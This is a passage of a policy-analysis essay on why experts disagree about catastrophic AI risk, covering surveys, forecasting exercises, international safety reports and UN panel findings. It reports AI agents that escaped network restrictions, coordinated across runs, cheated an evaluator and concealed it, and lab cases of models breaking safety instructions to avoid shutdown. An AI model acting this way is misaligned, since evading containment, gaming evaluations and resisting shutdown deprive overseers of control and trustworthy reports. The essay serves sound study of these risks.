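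Some optimists reject premise 2 because engineers design AI, whereas animals evolved. They argue that a designed machine has no hunger, fear or wish to dominate, so it has no motive for harming anyone. Worried scientists reply that even without a survival instinct, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because it cannot achieve the goal otherwise. They call this instrumental convergence. They also point out that developers do not write a modern system's goals by hand, but train it until it behaves well. A system can behave well in training and still have learned the wrong goal, as did the agent that learned to go to a place instead of collecting a coin.

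Narayanan and Kapoor have a better objection. They argue that a system that misread its instructions badly enough to be dangerous would also fail at small tasks, so nobody would trust it with large ones. This argument works for a clumsy system, but less well for one that understands what its developers want to see and behaves accordingly until it has more power.

On premise 3, LeCun's remarks about leaky sandboxes amount to a claim that competent engineers can keep AI contained. Yet he also told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint that week, citing it as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm. LeCun concludes that laboratories need better security, while the researcher concludes that those with poor security should worry about what they are trying to contain. Even if containment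 failures are preventable, they remain a danger if the laboratories do not prevent them.

Yampolskiy rejects the idea that any safeguards could be adequate. He argues that permanent control would require writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, which nobody has done with any complex program. That is a very high standard. Airliners fly safely with software that has bugs, because engineers plan for faults and contain them.

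Whether that comparison holds depends on premise 4. LeCun argues that every technological breakthrough has produced countermeasures. He says personal AI assistants will screen out manipulative messages from hostile AI much as filters stop spam, and new techniques will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover and learn from cyberattacks, but not from extinction. LeCun's historical pattern is real, but it comes entirely from disasters that left survivors, so it cannot show that a disaster without survivors is impossible. It is also true that no technology has ever caused one.

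### One sentence in 2023

In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make it a priority to reduce the danger that AI wipes out humanity, as with nuclear war and pandemics. A San Francisco nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, drafted it. In the preamble, the organisers said they wanted to make it easier for people to voice concerns about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

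The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the scientists who wrote the standard AI textbook and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. AI professors from Chinese universities also signed. Leaders of Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, did not sign.

Many people could sign the sentence because it committed them to little. It gave no probability, so a scientist who thought extinction 1% likely could sign it alongside one who thought it 50% likely. It did not mention misalignment, so a signatory might have worried more about a terrorist using AI to engineer a virus than about an AI disobeying its operators. It also did not ask anyone to stop building more powerful systems, and the three chief executives went on doing so. Scientists can evidently agree that a risk deserves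 priority without agreeing on how large it is, but the statement does not indicate what they would give up to reduce it.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and left the industry, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon considered their safety work inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, but did not call it fake. He argued that these people see the hazards and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make the decision to continue alone.

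Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). This might be because senior people know more about what the systems can do, or because Anthropic attracted and promoted people who already believed in the danger. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

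Paul Christiano's view carries more weight than most. He co-created the standard method for training chatbots with human feedback, used to head AI safety at the US government's testing centre, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent that same September. He wrote then that rapid progress posed a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes this statement alongside his November lecture in Toronto, where he told the audience that an AI accident was probably the most likely cause of death for most of them.

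Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that humans now make, and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he thinks there is a high risk of this within three years and that many people would probably die. He puts the risk for the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

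He also told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year. If both figures cover roughly the same year, he seems to think such a system would have about a three-in-ten chance of taking over. Someone who expects slower progress could accept that judgement and still put next year's risk near zero. In the same interview, Christiano said that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

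A few days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for the industry to slow down. Veiga reports that he warned that large numbers of AI agents acting together might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not spend more time on safeguards. He also set out a plan for companies and governments to keep increasingly capable models aligned with the instructions and values of responsible people. He proposed pacing development, which is less than Coxon's argument seems to require.

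Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, answered that there was a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030. He wanted companies to develop AI faster but hold back unsafe products, and he opposed new AI-specific laws because he considers safety each company's engineering responsibility (IANS, 2026, *AI poses 'zero' pc risk of world's end by 2030*). He said, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else" (Shilov, 2026, *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*).

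Huang's figure contradicts Hubinger's less than the headlines implied, because Hubinger was talking about the next ten years and Huang about the next four. Someone could believe that AI will certainly not end the world by 2030 and that it has a 10% chance of doing so by 2036. Huang's zero does conflict with the belief, which Coxon attributed to laboratory staff, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But no one can support an exact zero with evidence about a technology that changes every few months, so the figure is better understood as a way of saying that the idea is not worth discussing.

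### What each of them stands to gain

Each side has accused the other of bad motives. Huang suggested that people who warn of doom have hidden motives, and Hong (2026) quotes him in its headline, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. LeCun said that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism. The table separates scientists from executives and lists interests that might influence them.

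| Person | Work | Interest that might influence them |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio | Scientists at universities | Their public reputations now depend partly on the warnings |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Scientists at a university | They are known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI |
| LeCun | Scientist and company founder | His company, AMI Labs, develops AI for industry and could suffer from strict rules |
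| Hubinger | Scientist at Anthropic | His team matters more if the risk is real, but his employer profits from AI |
| Coxon | Former researcher at Anthropic | He left two months before his shares in the company would have vested |
| Christiano | Scientist and OpenAI board member | He heads an alignment research centre and helps oversee a company he criticises |
| Amodei | Executive, formerly a researcher | A slowdown for everyone could protect a leading company, but public fear could hurt it |
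| Huang | Executive | Nvidia sells the chips that fast development requires |

The accusations are hard to reconcile. Huang's remark implies that talk of extinction is a sales pitch, which ought to help the companies, but LeCun called it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and thinks it harms the whole industry. The evidence of sincerity is clearest for Coxon, because speaking out cost him money. He told Axios that he had nothing more to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

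Financial interests also fail to explain when these people formed their opinions. Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety together in 2016, before Anthropic existed (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). LeCun put the risk near zero while he worked for Meta and has kept that view since founding his own company. Their interests may make them slower to change their minds, but probably did not give them their beliefs. Policy proposals from executives deserve more suspicion than those from scientists, because the proposals decide who may sell what. Huang dislikes new AI laws and Amodei wants a slower pace, and each preference would suit a company like his.

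### Whether sceptics have simply not read the arguments

Another explanation is that sceptical researchers do not know the arguments for severe risk. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms and whether they agreed with nine statements.

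Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. Those in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The first group generally wanted AGI sooner than the second.

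The clusters correspond closely to the premises of the argument for severe risk. Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Opinion was divided on unintended goals, with 51% expecting advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and 37% thinking future AI would be a tool without goals. Another question found that 35% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who doubted parts of the argument still thought its conclusion deserved attention.

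Only 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Those who were more familiar with such ideas tended to be more concerned. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

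There is only weak evidence that experts dismiss AI risk because they are unfamiliar with safety concepts. In Field's survey, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was 0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sample included at most ten safety researchers, most of whom came through the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work and learned the vocabulary in a community that takes the risk seriously. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same data to argue that fear comes from unfamiliarity with engineering.

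In an experiment within the survey, respondents read one of four short texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and a neutral magazine article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions changed little, and the differences between texts were too small to distinguish from chance. However, only 87 people got past the reading stage, and a few minutes' reading is a poor test of whether deeper knowledge changes minds. Unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot explain LeCun's scepticism, since he has already encountered them.

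### Eight weeks of trying to agree

After its Persuasion Tournament ended with sceptics and people concerned about AI still disagreeing, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people from each camp and asked them to work out together why they disagreed. They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, writing forecasts and talking online and by video. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives each group's median answers.

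| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

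After the sceptics had worked on the arguments for a median of 80 hours, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 150 times theirs. The concerned group's estimate had fallen by a fifth, but many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the other side's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the problem. These results count strongly against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

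Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to one of its top questions to close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

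That figure is an average over possible answers, so it can hide a large change. For example, a sceptic might put the risk at 0.1% but say that a frightening test result would raise it to 5%. If the sceptic gives that result only a 2% chance, it adds just about a tenth of a percentage point to the average. The small expected movement in 2023 therefore means that neither side expected an event that would bring them together, though such an event may still be possible.

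The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research. The sceptics were generally not persuaded by theoretical arguments, but said they would respond to lethal new technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power. In July 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, though Veiga notes that people had disabled some of the safeguards. LeCun blamed the sandboxes. He did not take part in the collaboration, and sceptics who did may have reacted differently. Still, his response shows how a demonstration can fail to persuade, because someone who expects AI to be controllable can nearly always attribute a failure to human error.

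The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fate of large mammals, many of which died out when more intelligent humans reached their continents. One commenter on the institute's post thought that the concerned side relies on long theoretical arguments only because it is predicting a break with history, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. A third pointed out that the concerned participants had summed up their own case the other way round, with humanity's survival as the outcome that required many things to go right.

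This dispute differed somewhat from the one between Hinton and LeCun. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, not AI specialists, and the concerned experts were recruited through the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruism movement. Two groups of deep-learning scientists might have persuaded each other more easily. But these participants had time, goodwill and payment, which scientists arguing through newspapers generally lack.

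### Words, facts, standards of evidence and values

Some of the disagreement is about words. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about any severe harm over 1,000 years, rather than only existential catastrophe by 2100, the two groups' estimates were 30% and 40%. The longer period partly explains these estimates, but so does the wider definition, which included large declines in population or wellbeing. The AI takeover Christiano describes might leave most people alive, so Huang could deny that the world will end without addressing it. Some people describe agents as having gone rogue when LeCun sees the same agents as having done what they were asked.

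Scientists can also disagree because they interpret the word "could" differently. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and that three others might have one. If somebody asks how confident you are that a star will come up, one in six is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say four in six, even though the die is the same. A scientist who says that AI could kill everyone may be counting every side that might have a star, while a sceptic counts only the one that certainly does. Agreeing on definitions would remove this part of the dispute without any experiment.

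A larger part of the disagreement concerns facts, including facts about the future. Across 7,526 pairs of contradictory arguments about existential risk, Koçak and colleagues looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. On average, 40% were about what causes what, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about present facts, 11% were about values and 4% were about definitions. The percentages are rough because the speakers were all guests on one podcast and language models classified the disagreements. The method also compared the arguments people gave, which may differ from their actual reasons.

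New evidence can settle many of these factual disputes. Observing AI's progress will show whether its abilities grow gradually, and experiments can show whether training produces hidden goals or whether an oversight method catches them. Premise 4 is the exception, because only a catastrophe would prove that one is irreversible, though researchers can study how well societies recover from smaller failures. The collaboration's results suggest that much of the other evidence will also come late, because questions that would be resolved by 2030 explained so little of the gap. Governments that wait for scientists to agree may wait well into the 2030s.

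Standards of evidence are harder to change than beliefs about facts. Koçak and colleagues had no category for such standards, so a guest who distrusts long chains of theory would appear in their results as someone who disagrees about causes. People with different standards can draw different conclusions from the same test, as they did with the hacks of 2026. Evidence can help indirectly if one side's forecasts for 2030 prove much more accurate. Until then, each side can keep treating the other's method as the mistake. LeCun calling Amodei "deluded" and Huang questioning people's motives suggest that this has begun. Koçak and colleagues warn that a dispute now mainly about causes and forecasts could harden into one about identity and values, which evidence would not resolve.

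Differences in values explain less of the split than the tone of the argument implies, since LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. But people who agree about the danger may still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for new medicines or greater wealth, and about who has the right to decide. Coxon and Hubinger both believe that AI could kill everyone and that their industry is not ready. Coxon thought it wrong to keep building AI under those conditions and resigned, while Hubinger stayed to work on the problem. They may have disagreed about how much good a researcher can do from inside a company, which is partly a question of fact. Better estimates of the risk would not settle whether private companies are entitled to take it.

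## How international scientific panels report the disagreement

A government that does not want to choose between Hinton and LeCun can ask a panel of scientists for a joint assessment. Since 2023, governments have set up two such projects, the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations. Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Neither has quantified the risk of losing control of AI, so governments have to rely on written descriptions of the risk, and the wording has changed from one document to the next.

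### Three editions of one report

Countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the first project in November 2023. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024. In his foreword, Bengio wrote that experts agreed in some areas and disagreed in others, especially about systems nobody had built yet. He thought analyzing the disagreements would help policymakers and encourage the research needed to settle them. The interim report also had a section near the end headed "Differing views".

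The full version, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors. It has no such section, but its main text divides experts into three groups. Some consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

That is a fair description of the range, but it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. It would be equally true if nine in ten experts thought loss of control implausible or if nine in ten thought it likely. "Modest" also has no fixed meaning, so a researcher who puts the risk at 2% could belong to the group that considers it implausible or the group that considers it modest. Surveys such as the one by AI Impacts give a better measure of the proportions.

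Some contributors to the January 2025 report disagree with each other in public. Hinton was a senior adviser, and so were the more sceptical Narayanan and Dietterich. Kapoor helped write the report. LeCun did not contribute to it. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the report's advisory panel, and the United States nominated Saif Khan of its Commerce Department.

People on several sides of the argument could therefore agree on how to describe it. Agreeing committed them to little, because the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any individual adviser or writer, or of any government. The contributors also wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

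A joint report can become outdated before it is published. The International AI Safety Report was finished on 5 December 2024 and published in January. In between, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note admitting that he and many other experts had until recently thought this out of reach. Such surprises bear directly on the dispute over AI's dangers, because experts disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how fast AI is progressing.

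In the February 2026 edition, which the United States declined to back, Bengio and colleagues again wrote that opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varied greatly, and again gave no probability. They still judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a severe loss of control. But they explained the disagreement more fully, by treating ability, propensity and opportunity as separate conditions for losing control. This helps a government more than the three groups do, because researchers can investigate each condition separately.

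The 2026 edition also reported that AI models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently elsewhere. This makes the dispute harder to settle in the sceptics' favour, because good behaviour in tests is the evidence they would most naturally cite.

### The UN panel's forty members

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, despite American opposition. SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) compares the panel's ambitions to those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Two members come from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. All 40 serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa,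 an investigative reporter from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report in July. The members described their mandate as scientific, not political, which means documenting the evidence, the points on which scientists agree and disagree, and the most urgent gaps to fill. Their work informs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments, but they do not recommend policies. The General Assembly also excluded military AI from their remit, which leaves out some of the systems that the United States and China have most reason to fear in each other's hands.

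The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. ("Unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous".) This rule helped 40 people from very different disciplines publish a report less than five months after their appointment. It also lets members sign the report without telling readers that they think the passages on loss of control are wrong.

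Governments should not treat the same warning in the UN report and the International AI Safety Report as two independent findings. At least four members of the UN panel besides Bengio had contributed to the January 2025 edition of the safety report. The UN report also cites the 2026 edition for its account of how AI behaviour can diverge from human goals.

### What the July 2026 report says about control

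According to the panel's July report, there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. Scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and cases of agents failing to do so are accumulating. To avoid being shut down, AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions.

The panel's members expect the risk of losing control of AI agents to grow "significantly" as the agents get more freedom to act. They consider current oversight inadequate because it cannot reliably detect a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions. They also note that AI reportedly writes 75% of developers' new code, a feedback loop that some forecasters expect to speed up AI progress. The panel thinks this also makes loss of control more likely, because systems that could outsmart people may be harder to control.

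Sceptics could accept much of this. Someone who expects highly autonomous systems to arrive slowly can agree that nobody yet knows how to control them. The statement that the risk is growing doesn't specify how large it is, and a risk that grows significantly from one in a million may still be tiny. According to the UN's page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's abilities. People with very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe could accept that too.

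The panel was more open about disagreement when it wrote about the economy. It reported forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply, and it named some of the assumptions behind the differences. It also reported that economists and other forecasters disagree mostly about what AI will do to the labour market, and much less about how fast AI will advance. It gave no range and no comparable explanation for loss of control, where experts' estimates differ even more.

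The panel also listed examples of subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, AI-assisted biological weapons and the environment, but not loss of control. The list was not meant to be complete, but a reader could reasonably infer from it that the members are more confident about loss of control than about jobs. That seems unlikely, given how much AI researchers disagree about loss of control.

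### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 21 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to its summary, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks between May and July. The agents got past restrictions on their network access and communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

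Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool that nobody had designed for communication between agents. They gained unauthorised access to the internet and to administrator accounts. Some "sacrificed" themselves for the benefit of the group, though this description of their behaviour does not establish a motive.

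The brief explains how training can produce such behaviour. As in the coin experiment, developers reward something other than what they want, in this case a high score. The agent may learn to get that score without doing the task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring process itself (reward tampering).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026) sets out two lessons. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as AI. The more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do.

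LeCun drew only the first lesson when he blamed insecure sandboxes. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. A sceptic could answer that OpenAI was training them to break into computers, so it is hardly surprising that they did. That explains the hacking well, but it explains less well why they cheated the evaluator and tried to hide it.

Bengio said that all three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The companies' computers were real, but the events began in OpenAI's own training and tests, and people eventually stopped the agents. Experts who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether humans have already lost control of AI once, because definitions of loss of control differ. The brief's definition covers any case in which people lack reliable control over an autonomous system, and OpenAI arguably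 lacked it for part of the summer. The International AI Safety Report uses a narrower standard that focuses on severe cases that people could hardly reverse, and the incident falls well short of it.

The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. METR's investigation made the brief less dependent on the companies' accounts. In July, the panel had warned that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Its members also noted that failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. Governments could share incident reports for that reason alone, even if they disagreed completely about the chance of extinction.

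### Uncertainty without reassurance

The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel adds that it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. The lack of an estimate is not evidence that people will lose control either.

People halted the agents, which shows that they could regain control of them, and a sceptic might cite this as a success for human oversight. It does not show that people could halt more capable agents. The panel objects to assuming that the same methods will keep working once agents can understand the safeguards and plan around them.

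The press release is more dramatic than the brief. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which sounds like a prediction of failure, although the brief makes none. Global Issues reported that the panel had called for safeguards to be adapted, but the brief reviews approaches from fields such as aviation and nuclear power without recommending any. The panel may not prescribe policy, but its members can give journalists their own views, and one member, Qinghua Lu, did say that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

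Other members gave journalists a different message on the same day, as New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reported. Asked about Coxon's warning at an event in New York, Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't. Ressa complained that people discuss AI risk as though either everyone will die or it hardly matters.

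Barral's employer would benefit from a calmer public debate, but her remarks were about rhetoric, and none of the three speakers denied the danger. Bengio, who is far more worried than most of his colleagues, also disliked the shouting, because "someone else can also shout very loudly". He wanted a rational global discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

He also distinguished between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", which is where they still disagree. About the hack, they know that agents evaded restrictions and concealed cheating. They are extrapolating when they say that the same mechanisms could lead to far worse results in more capable agents. A sceptic can accept the first statement and reject the second, so this distinction shows where the two sides agree. The three groups in the 2025 report did not show this.

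An official who read only the headlines could report that UN scientists think safeguards are failing, which would be close to the truth. Another official, reading headlines from the same day, could report that UN scientists think the warnings are overblown, but that would confuse a complaint about tone with a judgement about risk.

### Agreeing on what to study

Scientists agree more easily on what to investigate than on what they will find. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions, met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of that meeting, divided the research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems people can trust, and controlling systems after they are in use. Neither the 2025 edition nor the 2026 edition required participants to agree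 on how likely a catastrophe is.

Suppose one researcher puts the risk at 1% and another at 30%, and somebody proposes testing whether AI agents obey an order to shut down. The first researcher expects them to obey, while the second expects some to resist. Both want the test, partly because each hopes the result will convince the other. The test would cost little compared with halting AI development, so even a 1% risk is enough to justify it.

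The 2025 consensus also argued that rival companies and countries have a common interest in some of this research. A method for detecting a dangerous fault can protect both rivals without revealing how to build a more powerful system. That common interest does not extend to all safety research, because a technique that makes AI more obedient can also make it more useful, and therefore more valuable to a competitor.

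The Singapore Consensus lists research problems, but it does not commit anyone to fund work on them or settle what governments should do if the research fails. The people who met in Singapore to discuss AI safety presumably already thought the subject deserved attention, so their agreement is little guide to the views of researchers who consider it a distraction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, sceptics and worried participants wanted different kinds of evidence, which suggests that people who agree to run an experiment may still disagree about its result. The Consensus is therefore a good basis for joint research but a poor one for a treaty limiting AI development.

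### How the UN panel settles disputes

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has downplayed its disagreements. The panel's mandate is to document them, yet its July report presents a broad consensus and does not explain how members decide what to write when they disagree. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish the level of agreement that counts as consensus, explain how it handles minority views and set out competing positions with the reasons for each.

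The critics, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, do not oppose the panel's existence. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. They slightly misquote the July report, giving its rule as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members had objected to something. The actual rule is that no member is *expected* to endorse every point. The correct wording supports their complaint just as well, because readers still cannot tell whether two members or nineteen objected to a passage.

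The lack of a published method matters especially for loss of control. Tucker and colleagues find it unclear why the July report emphasises catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI over the harms of existing systems, and note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. They do not question those members' integrity. Without a published method, however, a government cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the choice of members.

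They also ask whether governments can change the panel's findings, as they can with the IPCC's summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. According to the September press release, the findings are not subject to UN review or approval, which largely answers the question. The release does not cover how members settle disputes among themselves. But the July report was preliminary, and the next one is due by May 2027.

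### What calibrated terms would add and hide

Tucker and colleagues also recommend calibrated language, meaning words with fixed definitions that indicate how strong the evidence is. The IPCC has used such language for years. It rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Where it can estimate a probability, it uses a separate scale on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%.

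Confidence ratings would force the UN panel to separate claims that its July report makes in much the same tone. The panel could assign high confidence to the claim that AI agents sometimes violate their instructions, because researchers have observed this repeatedly. It would have to assign low confidence to any statement about the chance of a severe loss of control, because there is little direct evidence and experts disagree. Governments would then see at once which part of the argument is in dispute.

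The probability scale would work less well. The table applies it to four estimates from earlier in the debate, which concern slightly different outcomes and periods.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Narrowest matching IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics after the eight-week collaboration | 0.12% | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) |
| Median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey | 5% | Extremely unlikely (0–5%) |
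| Concerned group after the eight-week collaboration | 20% | Unlikely (0–33%) |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | Virtually certain (99–100%) |

The IPCC's likelihood terms overlap, so anything that is exceptionally unlikely is also unlikely. A panel of the sceptics and the concerned group could therefore unanimously call an AI catastrophe "unlikely", although one half thinks it far more probable than the other half does. The word would hide this disagreement and sound reassuring, even though it covers a 20% chance of catastrophe, which most governments would consider an emergency.

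A busy official may similarly misread "low confidence" as "low risk". The September brief avoids this by stating that uncertainty is not reassurance. If the UN panel adopts confidence ratings, it should keep that sentence.

The climate comparison also has limits, because climate scientists can base many of their probabilities on long records and physical models checked against past temperatures. Nobody has a record of severe losses of control to check a model against, so a probability from the UN panel would mostly summarise its members' opinions, and it might be more honest to present it that way. The panel could ask all 40 members for private estimates, using a precise definition and a fixed date, and publish the full spread without names. Forty selected people would not represent the whole profession, but readers would at least learn how much disagreement lay behind the phrase "broad agreement".

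Tucker and colleagues regard line-by-line approval as the most serious threat to the IPCC's independence, but it would help cooperation in one way, because governments that approve a sentence together know that the others have accepted it too. Because no government edits what the UN panel's scientists write, they can write more freely, but the US government also can't learn from their warnings what the Chinese government believes.

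## Whether states can share a risk that their experts dispute

To share a risk, two states must both be exposed to it, both believe that they are, and each know that the other believes it. They can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. When scientists disagree about misalignment, each government has to decide which scientists to believe and guess which ones its rival believes. A wrong guess can start a race that neither government wanted.

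### Exposure, belief and mutual knowledge

States may share a danger that none of them has noticed. Many fish stocks crash once they fall below a critical size, but nobody knows what that size is or can count the fish directly. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, point out that catches may give no warning of a crash, perhaps because boats improve or because the remaining fish gather together. All the countries that fish such a stock stand to lose it, but their good catches suggest that nothing is wrong.

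People can also believe in a danger that nobody faces. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, cites the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Before the test, scientists calculated that the chance was small. Some sceptics expect the fear of misaligned AI to prove unfounded too.

Two governments can agree without both knowing it. In 1978 the United States wanted West Germany to stimulate its economy. According to *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured doing so but pretended to be reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected the truth. An American official who relied on Schmidt's public statements would have misjudged him. A government could hide a fear of AI in the same way, perhaps to win larger concessions in exchange for restraint.

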